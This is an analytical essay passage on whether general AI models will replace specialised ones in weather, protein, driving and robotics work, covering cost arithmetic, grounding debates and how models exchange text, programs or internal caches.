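Broader weather models may replace narrow ones sooner than general reasoning systems do. *A foundation model for the Earth system* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Aurora, which was trained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. Its developers then adapted it separately to air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones, and it beat the operational systems for each. This kind of transfer within one physical field reduces the number of specialised models the field needs, but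 Aurora is still specialised, since it can't answer questions about proteins or plan an experiment.

General models look more likely to replace specialised ones for proteins than for weather. A protein's sequence is already a string of letters, and the main archive of measured structures is public, so any developer can train on it. The output is also short enough for a model to write as text. A protein of 400 amino acids has about 3,200 atoms, not counting hydrogen. With three coordinates per atom and around four tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per coordinate, a structure takes about 38,000 tokens, which cost about $2 at Astra's prices. Accuracy is the hard part, because an error smaller than the width of an atom can change the prediction of whether a drug fits.

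A fair comparison of general and specialised models would use protein structures that laboratories measured after both systems finished training. It would also record whether the general model worked out each structure itself or ran a specialised program like ESMFold2. Without that record, a high score could be evidence either that general models can replace specialised ones or that they still rely on them.

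In materials science, general training has already proved useful where data is scarce. In *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, Jablonka, Schwaller and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3 a little extra training on plain-English questions about chemicals and materials. One task was to predict whether a mixture of metals would form a single uniform phase. With about 50 examples, GPT-3 did about as well as a purpose-built model trained on more than 1,000. Its advantage over conventional methods was greatest when there were few examples, as we would expect from the transfer formula.

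In the coating search, a general model might not need the materials model for unusual ceramics that few people have measured, which are probably where the discoveries are. But a specialist model trained on a large database would be harder to beat on common compounds.

### Driving

Waymo's driverless taxis are perhaps the strongest specialised AI in any physical sector. They give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

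On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year.

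The safety record and the ban are compatible. An average crash rate is a sum over conditions,

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of miles driven in condition $i$, and $r_i$ is the crash rate there relative to human drivers. Waymo's $R$ is 0.18. Suppose that 0.1% of its miles were near active roadworks, and that its cars were ten times as dangerous as people there. Those miles would add only 0.01 to the total. A specialist can have an excellent average and still be unfit for a rare situation, and roadworks are awkward because their layout changes from day to day.

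A general model might well recognise from a picture that police are holding back traffic on purpose. But in Anthropic's robot tests the general models made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, and a car at 65 miles an hour travels 73 to 145 metres in the time one decision takes. A model deciding at that rate could tell the driving system to slow down or choose another road, but it could not steer the car.

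Waymo has tried a closer combination. Its research model EMMA, described by Hwang, Xu and colleagues in 2024, was a version of Google's general model Gemini trained further on driving. It wrote the car's planned path as text. Training it to plan paths, detect objects and map the road together improved its results on all three tasks. However, it could handle only a few camera images at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing. Later models may have overcome some of these limits. Any successor would still have to learn from driving data, which companies like Waymo have but most AI developers lack.

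### Four things that "replacement" can mean

When people say that general models will replace specialists, they may have quite different outcomes in mind. The coating search shows how they differ.

| Outcome | In the coating search | Effect on the network argument |
|---|---|---|
| The general model does the task itself | It predicts how much each ceramic expands | The specialist drops out |
| It calls the specialist | It sends each composition to the materials model | The network stands |
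| It absorbs the specialist's data | Its developers train it on the materials database | The specialist drops out, though someone must still make new measurements |
| It builds a specialist on demand | It trains a small model for this class of ceramics | A network remains, but one general model can produce it |

A general model that calls a specialised model has not replaced it. When a customer asks the general model for a forecast, a weather model still produces it. The customer may not notice, because people deal only with the general model.

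Whether a general model can absorb specialised data depends on who owns the data. Developers can download protein structures, but a cement works may never hand over its kiln records. Belova and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals and engineering firms, which keep valuable documents private to protect patients or trade secrets. The model would also have to absorb new data whenever conditions change, because a kiln with a new lining behaves differently from the one in last year's training data.

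General models can already build specialised systems on demand in simple settings, and this ability may matter most. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played unfamiliar puzzle games when it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, a second to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

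This outcome is compatible with the claim that a network *could* be superintelligent, because the specialists that the general model builds may do things it can't do unaided. But it weakens the forecast that a network will be superintelligent *first*. If a general model can make any specialist it needs in an afternoon, other people's specialists give the network no head start. They could still give it one if the general model can't get the data it needs to build its own, or if testing a new specialist takes months. For example, anyone can use weather records going back to 1979 to train a rival to AIFS, but training a rival to the kiln model requires access to the kiln.

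### Price, speed and running on the device

A specialist that is no more accurate than a general model may still be worth having because it is cheaper or faster. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of input to GPT-6 Astra and $50 per million tokens of output. Suppose a factory has a model look at vibration readings from its machines, with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out each time. Each query costs

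$$2{,}000 \times \frac{\$10}{10^6} + 500 \times \frac{\$50}{10^6} = \$0.045$$

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler estimates that small specialised models have 10 to 100 times the throughput of a large one for the same money. At that ratio, the specialised model costs 0.045 to 0.45 cents a query. With 100,000 readings a day, the factory would pay $4,500 a day for Astra and $45 to $450 for the specialised model.

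Mistakes can easily wipe out the saving. If each query costs $c$, the model is right with probability $p$, and a wrong answer costs the factory $L$, then the expected cost per query is

$$c + (1-p)\,L$$

If the specialist is right 97% of the time and Astra 99%, and a wrong answer costs $5 in wasted inspection, the specialist costs 15 cents a query including errors, even at the higher of its two prices. Astra costs 9.5 cents. At these accuracy rates and prices, Astra is cheaper whenever a mistake costs more than about $2.

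Running the same model at lower reasoning effort can also cost more. In ARC Prize's standard test, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The extra reasoning probably helped it avoid many wasted moves.

Weather forecasting is different because writing maps as text is expensive. AIFS's grid covers the Earth with roughly 650,000 points, about 28 km apart. At two tokens per point, a general model would need 1.3 million tokens to write one temperature map, which would cost $65. Forecasting temperature alone, at 13 heights and 40 time steps, takes 520 maps, or $33,800. AIFS produces these and all its other maps in two and a half minutes, which costs about 17 cents if its graphics processor rents for $4 an hour. The general model would therefore cost about 200,000 times as much, without considering whether its forecast would be accurate.

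Engineers would have no good reason to make a general model write out a forecast number by number. The model could call AIFS for the price of a short message, or a future version could produce maps directly. The comparison is therefore of little use for predicting how long AIFS will remain more accurate, but it does mean that falling text prices are unlikely to make AIFS redundant soon.

When decisions can't wait, speed is a stronger reason than price to keep using specialised models. OpenAI's fast mode makes Astra up to twice as fast for twice the price, which is not enough for a robot that needs decisions 200 times faster. Drexler notes that the strongest models for robot control have around 0.1 billion parameters or fewer, compared with hundreds of billions or more for the largest general models. A model that small can run on the machine itself, so a car in a tunnel or a tractor in a remote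 field keeps working without a connection, and a hospital can keep its records in the building.

Small general models can also run on local hardware. Drexler mentions one with about 8 billion parameters that does respectably at mathematics and programming. As such models improve, they will take over some on-device jobs that specialised models do now.

### Whether cheapness could lead to superintelligence

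If every specialist were just a cheaper way to do what the general model could already do, the network would have no abilities that the general model lacked. The benefit would come from dividing labour, as when a surgeon leaves paperwork to an assistant. That would be worth a great deal of money, but it wouldn't in itself be a reason to expect superintelligence.

Quantity can matter, though, when the definition includes a deadline. Genewein and colleagues ask a superintelligence to outdo tens of thousands of experts in perhaps a tenth of the time, and a system might fail simply because its owners can't afford enough attempts. Suppose a fraction $f$ of its spending goes on tasks that specialists could do equally well at $1/r$ of the price. Handing over those tasks multiplies the work it can do for the same money by

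$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/r}$$

If $f$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 100, the system can do about nine times as much work. If $f$ is 0.5, it can do only about twice as much, however cheap the specialists are, because the cost of using the general model doesn't shrink.

Nine times as much work would let the coating search screen 27,000 ceramics instead of 3,000, but it wouldn't help the general model understand why the best candidate flaked off. If the computing cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the general model alone could do nine times as much for the same money after about 19 months. A lead of that size could matter in a close race, but it would come from doing the work more cheaply, not from anything that only a network can do.

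## What contact with the physical world adds to a reasoning system

Specialists in physical sectors may offer general models a link to the physical world, as well as skill and low prices. A weather model starts from satellite and buoy readings, and a sensor in a robot's gripper registers whether the fingers have closed on a cup. Grounding usually means a link between a system's internal representations and the things they stand for, made through sensing, acting or checking. If general models need grounding and can get it only from specialists, the network argument has a reason to include specialists that falling prices can't undermine.

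Contact with the physical world can give a reasoning system meaning, prediction and correction. In the search for a turbine coating, meaning connects the word "flaking" in a general model's output to ceramic coming off a blade. Prediction is how accurately the system forecasts when a coating will flake. Correction is whether a coating that flakes early changes what the system does next. A system can have one of these without the others. The weather model AIFS predicts very well, but no observation corrects a ten-day forecast once it is running, while a thermostat responds to temperature changes without predicting them.

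### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem of meaning in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought the rule-based AI programs of his day were in the same position, and that any meaning in their symbols was "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He proposed tying a basic stock of words to sensory representations and building the rest by combining them. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a description.

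*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applies the problem to language models. In its thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus can manage small talk. But it can't help when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how the build went, or later asks what weapon to make from some sticks as a bear approaches, because it has never connected "coconut" or "stick" with an object. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They conclude from the thought experiment that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

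The practical part of this argument no longer holds. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore assume an octopus that is never detected, and ask whether its words refer to anything. In their view, Harnad's remedy doesn't settle this, because it connects words to sensory representations without explaining what connects those representations to the world. They argue that some language models do have the right causal connection to the world, particularly those trained using people's judgements of their answers. They also argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to refer to anything.

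Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to models trained on pure form. They accept that a model might learn meaning from text paired with photographs, and that unit tests, which state what a piece of code should output for a given input, would give a model partial grounding in a programming language. Developers now train general models on images and reward them for code that passes tests, so the argument no longer covers these models.

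Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments has been partly tested. They imagined giving a model large amounts of text and many photographs, with no link between the two, then asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match words with pictures from structure alone. If "cat" lies closer to "dog" than to "lorry" in a language model, and pictures of the three follow the same pattern in an image model, then aligning the two patterns can pair words with pictures. This worked for many of the problems they tried, without any labelled pairs. Counting jumping dogs is much harder, but unpaired text evidently contains some information about which pictures its words describe.

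Whether a network is superintelligent depends little on this dispute and much more on prediction and correction, because the definitions mostly concern what a system can do. For example, a coating can last 500 hours whether or not the word "coating" meant anything to the model that proposed it.

### The case for learning from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue that AI has to learn mainly from its own experience. They think imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't exceed them across many important subjects, because new discoveries are not yet in the data. They want rewards to come from results, such as measured strength when an agent is looking for a stronger material, because an expert who rates proposals in advance will mark down good ideas that look wrong.

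Silver and Sutton write that without contact with the physical world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their best argument is historical. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People got past each stage by running experiments.

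Their evidence comes mostly from non-physical domains. AlphaProof, a mathematics system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. Physics World describes Silver showing an audience a video of a baby handling toys to illustrate how machines might learn, but his own successes have been in games and mathematics. His company takes the idea further by training agents with no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. These examples, along with the many recent AI results in mathematics, are good evidence that correction helps systems learn, but they don't show that the correction has to be physical. It does have to be physical for a ceramic coating, because only a furnace test can show whether the coating works.

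Silver and Sutton also want agents to have a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t,\ a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the action. AIFS has nearly the same form but no $a_t$, because no agent controls the weather. The action term lets an agent compare several plans before trying any of them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is the best-known advocate of world models. He has long held that predicting text will not give machines a working grasp of the physical world, and that they should learn it largely from sensory data such as video. His preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compact summary, rather than every pixel, of what is missing or comes next.

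In People's Daily Online's *物理人工智能，加速走进现实世界* (2026), an article on AI in the physical world, Ma Xiaojian of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence says that large models reproduce human language, knowledge and reasoning, but that human intelligence also lies in interacting with physical things. Developers can train a robot model on video and robot recordings and then refine it on a real robot, but they can't yet collect enough interaction data cheaply. They can also train it in a simulated copy of a real place, though simulators still get some of the physics wrong, or have a language model write the robot's control programs.

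Ma expects these methods to merge. This position is more moderate than Silver and Sutton's, because a language model that writes control programs may have learned only from recorded data.

### The case that recorded data is enough

Text, images and video are records of contact with the world. A model trained on a century of laboratory reports learns from the corrections their writers made after experiments proved them wrong. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) proposes that language exists to let people learn new categories from what others tell them instead of by trial and error, provided that they have already learned the meaning of some words through direct experience. On this view, a general model needs only a little contact of its own, or perhaps none, and can learn the rest by reading.

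With the right training, a language model seems able to learn a good deal of the structure of the visible world from text. In *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun trained a small text model on Wikipedia alone and compared its representations with those of DINOv2, a model trained only on images. The small model's representations matched DINOv2's better than those of any other language model they tested, including one over 2,000 times larger. They used a few hundred image–text pairs to help choose the training method, but trained no network on them.

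Balestriero and LeCun also prove that there is a limit. Let $x$ be a text, $y$ the image it goes with, and $g(y)$ the image model's representation. The most that any text model can recover is the average representation of the images that fit the text:

$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,g(y) \mid x\,]$$

If the captions mention a cone but never its colour, no text model can recover the colour, even with a better method or more image-caption pairs. Captions that mention colour would raise the limit on what the model can recover. The argument over recorded data therefore depends on how much of what matters in physical work people have written down or filmed. For cooking or road signs, they may have recorded nearly everything. But a video of a hand tightening a bolt doesn't record how hard the fingers press, and a cement works may have a kiln whose particular behaviour nobody has ever described.

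### What the recent tests show

General models not built to control robots can now pick up and place objects, and GPT-6 Astra beat 40 specialised robot policies on average. This is hard to reconcile with the view that physical skill must come from a robot's own experience. But these models often chose the right object and then missed it, and tests of perception suggest part of the reason.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when these models tried each variant four times, they got all 16 answers right for 86% of the groups on average.

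The best model's mistakes were oddly stubborn. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have had a perfect run of 16 with probability

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

but it managed this for 92.4% of the groups. Its errors must therefore cluster on a few questions, and allowing it four tries at each question raised its success only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Asking again is not much of a remedy for this kind of error.

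An AI judge attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second judge from another company put the share at 72%. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, so questions with an image drew wrong answers at least about twice as often as those without. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its rate of perfect runs rose by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 points on vision questions. People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and language.

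Other tests also point to perception as a weakness, but their results differ on how serious it is. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks to perception, 41% to inferring what a picture implies, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 16% of 2,876 perception items. *HumanVQA* (2026) is more reassuring. Of 518 items that nearly everyone got right, only two were missed by nine or more of eleven strong models. The difference is probably partly due to selection, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

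These results do not prove that AI needs a body. They concern still pictures, and only 16 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* test everyday physics, so they provide little evidence about predicting physical events and none about correction. Robot tests showed that better cameras and image tools can fix some perception errors. New releases seem to fix others. Perfect runs on vision questions rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 51 groups of questions.

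Physical practice doesn't guarantee broad competence. Candelon and Asséo describe a humanoid robot that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, and then crashed into a padded barrier because it could not stop.

### Whether grounding can be borrowed

If general models do lack contact with the world, they might get it through specialists. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) contrasts "sensorimotor toil", learning what a word means through one's own senses and actions, with "symbolic theft", borrowing meaning from words that are already grounded. A general model that reads a specialist's output is in effect doing the second. It might gain much of the specialist's grounding this way, or only another description of the world.

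Balestriero and LeCun tested something very like this in their main experiment. They took a model that had no language but had learned to represent simulations of physical systems, such as fluids stirred by heat. They used ten simulations with written descriptions to fit a simple conversion from this model's representations to those of a text model. For each new simulation, the system looked up the five closest descriptions in a collection of texts and put them in a language model's prompt along with a question.

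The language model received only a report from the specialist, not the simulation itself, yet it scored 66.2, compared with 51.3 for vision-language models fine-tuned on the same ten pairs. With five random descriptions in the prompt, its score fell to 36.4, so about 30 points, or a little under half the score, depended on what the specialist provided. However, the world was simulated, and the language model could learn only what existing descriptions expressed.

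A report can therefore also be a form of contact with the physical world. Nobody has ever seen an electron, and physicists study it through instrument readings. The more useful questions are whether the report would have been different if the world had been different, and whether the reader can check it.

A thermometer does well on both counts. Suppose the general model in the coating search reads the furnace's temperature from a sensor. If the furnace cools, the number drops, and a human engineer looking at the same display would learn no more. But suppose every reading has a constant offset $b$ as well as random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ readings then has a mean squared error of

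$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If a furnace's temperature sensor has a constant offset of 15 °C and a random error of 5 °C, a single reading is typically off by about 16 °C, and the average of a hundred is still off by about 15 °C. Taking more readings will never reveal the offset, but melting a scrap of gold in the furnace will, because gold is known to melt at 1,064 °C. The model has to order that test or rely on someone who has done it.

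A weather forecast is less directly connected to its subject. Friday's weather can't influence a forecast made on Monday, so when the two agree, it is because both follow from Monday's atmosphere. AIFS takes in observations only at the start, so 38 of the 40 rounds in a ten-day forecast work entirely from its own output. A general model that reads the forecast gets a far better prediction than it could make from the raw observations, but it gets correction only if something saves the forecast and compares it with what happened on Friday.

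When a robot reports a failed grasp, the general model gets back the result of its own choice. How much it should conclude depends on the robot. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to the cup being where it sent the gripper, and the robot fails to grasp 40% of the cups that are there. After one failure, the probability that the cup is there should be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.78$$

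After one failure, the cup is probably still there, and it would take three failures in a row, if they were independent, to make that unlikely. With a robot that misses only 5% of the time, one failure cuts the probability to 31%. The same failure message should therefore lead to another attempt if the robot often misses, and to a search of the table if it rarely does. General models have so far been poor at judging how far to rely on a robot. They trusted an unreliable controller in one experiment and overrode a good one in another.

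A single general model could read the furnace and gripper sensors itself, so of these three only the weather model has to be a specialist. The need for physical contact is therefore mainly a reason to connect AI to sensors and machines. It favours a network of specialists only where the raw signals are of little use until a trained model has interpreted them, as with the weather.

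## What a reasoner and a specialist can tell each other

A weather model can extract information from readings that a general model can make little use of, but this helps the general model only if the weather model can pass that information on. The network argument depends on this being possible through an interface such as a tool call. In the coating search, the materials model sent only three numbers per compound, with no measure of its uncertainty. Other kinds of message could carry more information but would have drawbacks.

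### Four kinds of message

| Message | What it carries well | Who can read it | What the two sides must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Goals, reasons, exceptions | People and general models | A language |
| Structured data | Exact quantities, labelled errors | People and ordinary software | A list of agreed fields |
| Program code | Procedures with conditions and loops | Programmers, and machines that have the functions | A set of functions |
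| Internal states | Whatever the sending network has computed | Only a matching or specially trained network | The same model, or a trained converter |

Real systems mix these. A tool call is structured data, for example, but one of its fields may hold an instruction in plain language.

Structured data is especially useful for reporting errors. In Pigey, the system Galanti and colleagues describe, a robot skill that fails returns a label such as "no grasp found" or "unreachable", so the general model can respond to each error differently. Structured data can also carry uncertainty, but only if a designer has provided a field for it.

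### How much a message can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 is a choice among 130,000 possibilities, so it can carry at most

$$\log_2 130{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits.}$$

An internal vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens. A colour camera with 640 by 360 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces

$$640 \times 360 \times 24 \times 30 \approx 166 \text{ million bits a second}$$

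before compression. To put that into tokens, a model would have to write nearly ten million of them every second.

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of models that exchange internal states, uses a similar comparison to explain the appeal of vectors. When a model selects a word, it discards the alternatives, their relative probabilities and its uncertainty. A longer message can restore some of this information, as Liu acknowledges, but it takes time to write.

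These figures are upper limits, and most of the capacity may carry nothing useful. A vector of random numbers fills all 65,536 bits but contains no useful information. A camera pointed at a closed furnace door sends almost the same picture 30 times a second. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* that one internal vector is equivalent to 236 to 471 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Their figures match those obtained by assuming that each number in the vector has three distinguishable values instead of 65,536.

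The decisions that matter can also be very small. Specifying which eight of the 3,000 candidates to keep in the coating search takes only

$$\log_2 \binom{3000}{8} \approx 77 \text{ bits,}$$

which would fit into five tokens if both sides had numbered the candidates.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements that the capacity figures don't distinguish. The format must be able to hold the necessary information, the sender must pick out the right evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly. The materials model's message had room for a fourth number, but its designers hadn't included one, so a wider channel wouldn't have helped.

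Receivers can also do worse with more information. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied general models that write programs to control robots. After each program ran, the models saw any error messages and printed output. They succeeded less often when they also saw the camera picture, and most often when they got another model's written description of the picture instead. Fu's team suspects the reason is that models rarely see code and pictures of physical work together in training.

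*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a similar result. The planner chose better instructions when it had a written description of where the objects were as well as the picture, even though a model had worked out those positions from the same picture. A description of which objects were touching helped even more, but that information came from the simulator, and a real robot might need touch sensors to get it. Both studies used general models that are now at least a generation old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes with pictures, so the benefit of written descriptions may have shrunk.

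### Words or vectors inside a robot

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot whose planner and controller communicate in English. The planner is a general model with extra training in physical reasoning, and the controller is a VLA that the planner calls as a tool. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides this into shorter steps, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may generate its own notes, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it moves.

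On eight long tasks, the VLA alone earned at most 44% of the available credit for progress, while the joined system often came close to 80%. With an ordinary general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner, failures were 44.5%. The specially trained planner cut them to 22%, mostly by reducing planning errors from 25.5% to 9%. The developers could swap planners without retraining the VLA because the planner and the VLA communicated in English.

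*Robix* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's planner for robots, which also sends short commands in words. In some tests a VLA carried out the commands, and in others a person did so by remote control. Very few interfaces between two models would let a person replace one of them.

A specialist may not respond properly to a reasoner's instructions even when the two share a language. Hu and colleagues took the VLA π0.5 and trained it further on a single instruction. When a planner then directed it, the success rate on three tasks fell from 73% to 32%, because the VLA had become less responsive to other instructions. This is a problem for the network argument, which needs specialists that are better than general models at their own work and still easy to direct. Narrow training may make them better at that work but harder to direct.

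Figure's humanoid controller Helix, introduced in 2025, passes information between its two networks as a vector instead of words. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene and the user's request, and produces a new vector seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, takes in the latest vector and its own camera images and outputs movements 200 times a second. Figure trained the two networks together on the final movements. Corrections for wrong movements passed back through the vector into the larger model, so training shaped what the vector contained.

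If Helix's vector had 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, sending eight vectors a second would take about 524,000 bits a second. A planner that sends a ten-token instruction every eight seconds uses at most 21 bits a second. The language link can work because the VLA has its own cameras, so the planner only has to specify which jacket and where to put it, without describing its folds.

Nobody can read Helix's vector directly, and another company's planner couldn't produce one that the small network could use. But the vector can express differences that have no convenient name, such as a slightly more cautious reach. It is hard to tell how much this improves the robot's work, because Helix and Gemini Robotics 1.5 differ in hardware, training data and tasks as well as in how their models communicate.

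### Programs as messages

A program can specify in advance how to respond to later results. In the coating search, the general model could send the laboratory a program that heats the disc, weighs it every 20 hours and stops if the disc has lost more than 2% of its mass. The laboratory's computer could then stop the test overnight without waiting for another message.

But a program can only call functions that the receiving machine has. *CaP-X* measured how much this matters by testing 12 general models on seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, with 100 attempts per task in each condition. In the easiest condition, people had written functions that did a large part of the job, such as finding and grasping a named object. In the hardest, the models had only basic functions, such as one that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. Success rates fell steadily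 as the researchers removed the ready-made functions.

With the basic pieces, programs written by experienced human programmers succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model's first attempt did as well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people had tested and corrected their programs.

The models did much better when they could revise their programs and receive written descriptions of the results. The researchers also built a library of nine functions from those that recurred in the models' successful programs, then had several models draft each program in parallel. The resulting system matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. So general models can build part of the shared vocabulary themselves.

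Programs also carry over well between machines. A small model that practised in simulation raised its success at stacking cubes on a real robot arm from 12% to 76% in 25 trials. The model had learned which functions to call and in what order, and the real arm had the same functions as the simulated one.

### Copying internal states

As a language model reads, it keeps a cache of numbers for every token in every layer so that it can refer back to them. One model can pass its cache to another, which then continues almost as if it had read the text itself, without needing a written summary from the first.

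The messages are very large. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in several of these experiments, stores about 1.2 million bits per token in its cache. A thousand tokens take up a few kilobytes as ordinary text but 147 megabytes in the cache. Transferring that much data is manageable inside a data centre but difficult over a tractor's weak mobile signal.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected different language models by training a converter between their caches, leaving the models unchanged. Accuracy was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when one model wrote its analysis as text for the other, and answers came 2.5 times faster on average. In one pairing, converting the cache took 0.09 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for writing the text.

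Most of the models were very small, and the main tests were multiple-choice questions. A weak sender could also mislead a stronger receiver. Little of the improvement seems to have come from using a different model. On one science test, the receiver scored 41.0% alone, 47.7% after ordinary further training on the same data, 52.5% when connected to a copy of itself, and 54.5% with another model's cache, which is only about two points more than with the copy.

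Zou and colleagues needed no converter because they used copies of the same model. The copies took roles such as planner and critic, reasoned in vectors instead of words, and passed on their caches. Compared with exchanging text, this raised average accuracy by 2.8% when the copies worked in sequence and by 4.6% when several sent their output to a summariser, and was about four times as fast in both arrangements. The more widely quoted gain of 14.6% is over a single model working alone.

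An improvement like this doesn't prove that the receiver used the sender's work. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong question. On mathematics, science and medical questions that the receiver could answer by itself, the swap made almost no difference. With Qwen3 models, the right cache added less than 2.8 points on every test. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver evidently needed a normal-looking cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from.

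The result was very different when the sender had information that the receiver lacked. The sender read four invented facts linking nonsense names to nonsense words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the cache containing those facts, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache containing irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about the same as guessing.

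*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports mixed effects from a smaller test of the same kind. On hard mathematics problems, sharing internal states raised a small model's score by 15 points, but about 8 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem. On easier problems, the right content helped the small model, but having a message at all hurt it. Both effects reversed in a larger model.

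The test with invented facts is the closest of these to a link between a reasoner and a specialist, because a materials model is useful when it has information that the general model lacks. The result is encouraging, but the receiver also answered perfectly when the researchers put the facts in its prompt as text. So internal states worked as well as text for facts that were easy to put into words. The important test for a specialist would use information that is hard to describe.

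Connecting different models is also harder than connecting copies. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with the released converter from *Cache-to-Cache*, they detected no transfer of the invented facts. Another system, which passes on about a third of the cache's layers, raised the score from roughly 23% to 32%. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) introduced a way for models of different sizes to share caches without a trained converter, but their caches must have matching dimensions, and the experiments used only models that divide text into tokens in the same way. All these methods share caches of text, which a weather model does not have.

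### A common language for machines

Pairwise converters become impractical in a large network. With $n$ different models, a separate converter for each pairing of sender and receiver means $n(n-1)$ converters, or 9,900 for 100 models. If every model could translate into and out of a common format, $2n$ converters would be enough, or 200 for 100 models.

Drexler proposed such a format in *QNRs* (2021), short for "quasilinguistic neural representations". It would replace the words of a sentence with vectors and the grammar with a graph, a set of points joined by links. A message about a coating might have one point for the ceramic and one for the metal, with a link for the difference in their expansion. Each point or link could carry shades of meaning and degrees of confidence that a word can't, and neural networks could learn to read and write the graphs. Drexler hoped machines would build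 a shared literature in this format by translating human texts into it and adding their own findings. The explicit structure should also make a message easier to inspect than a bare vector.

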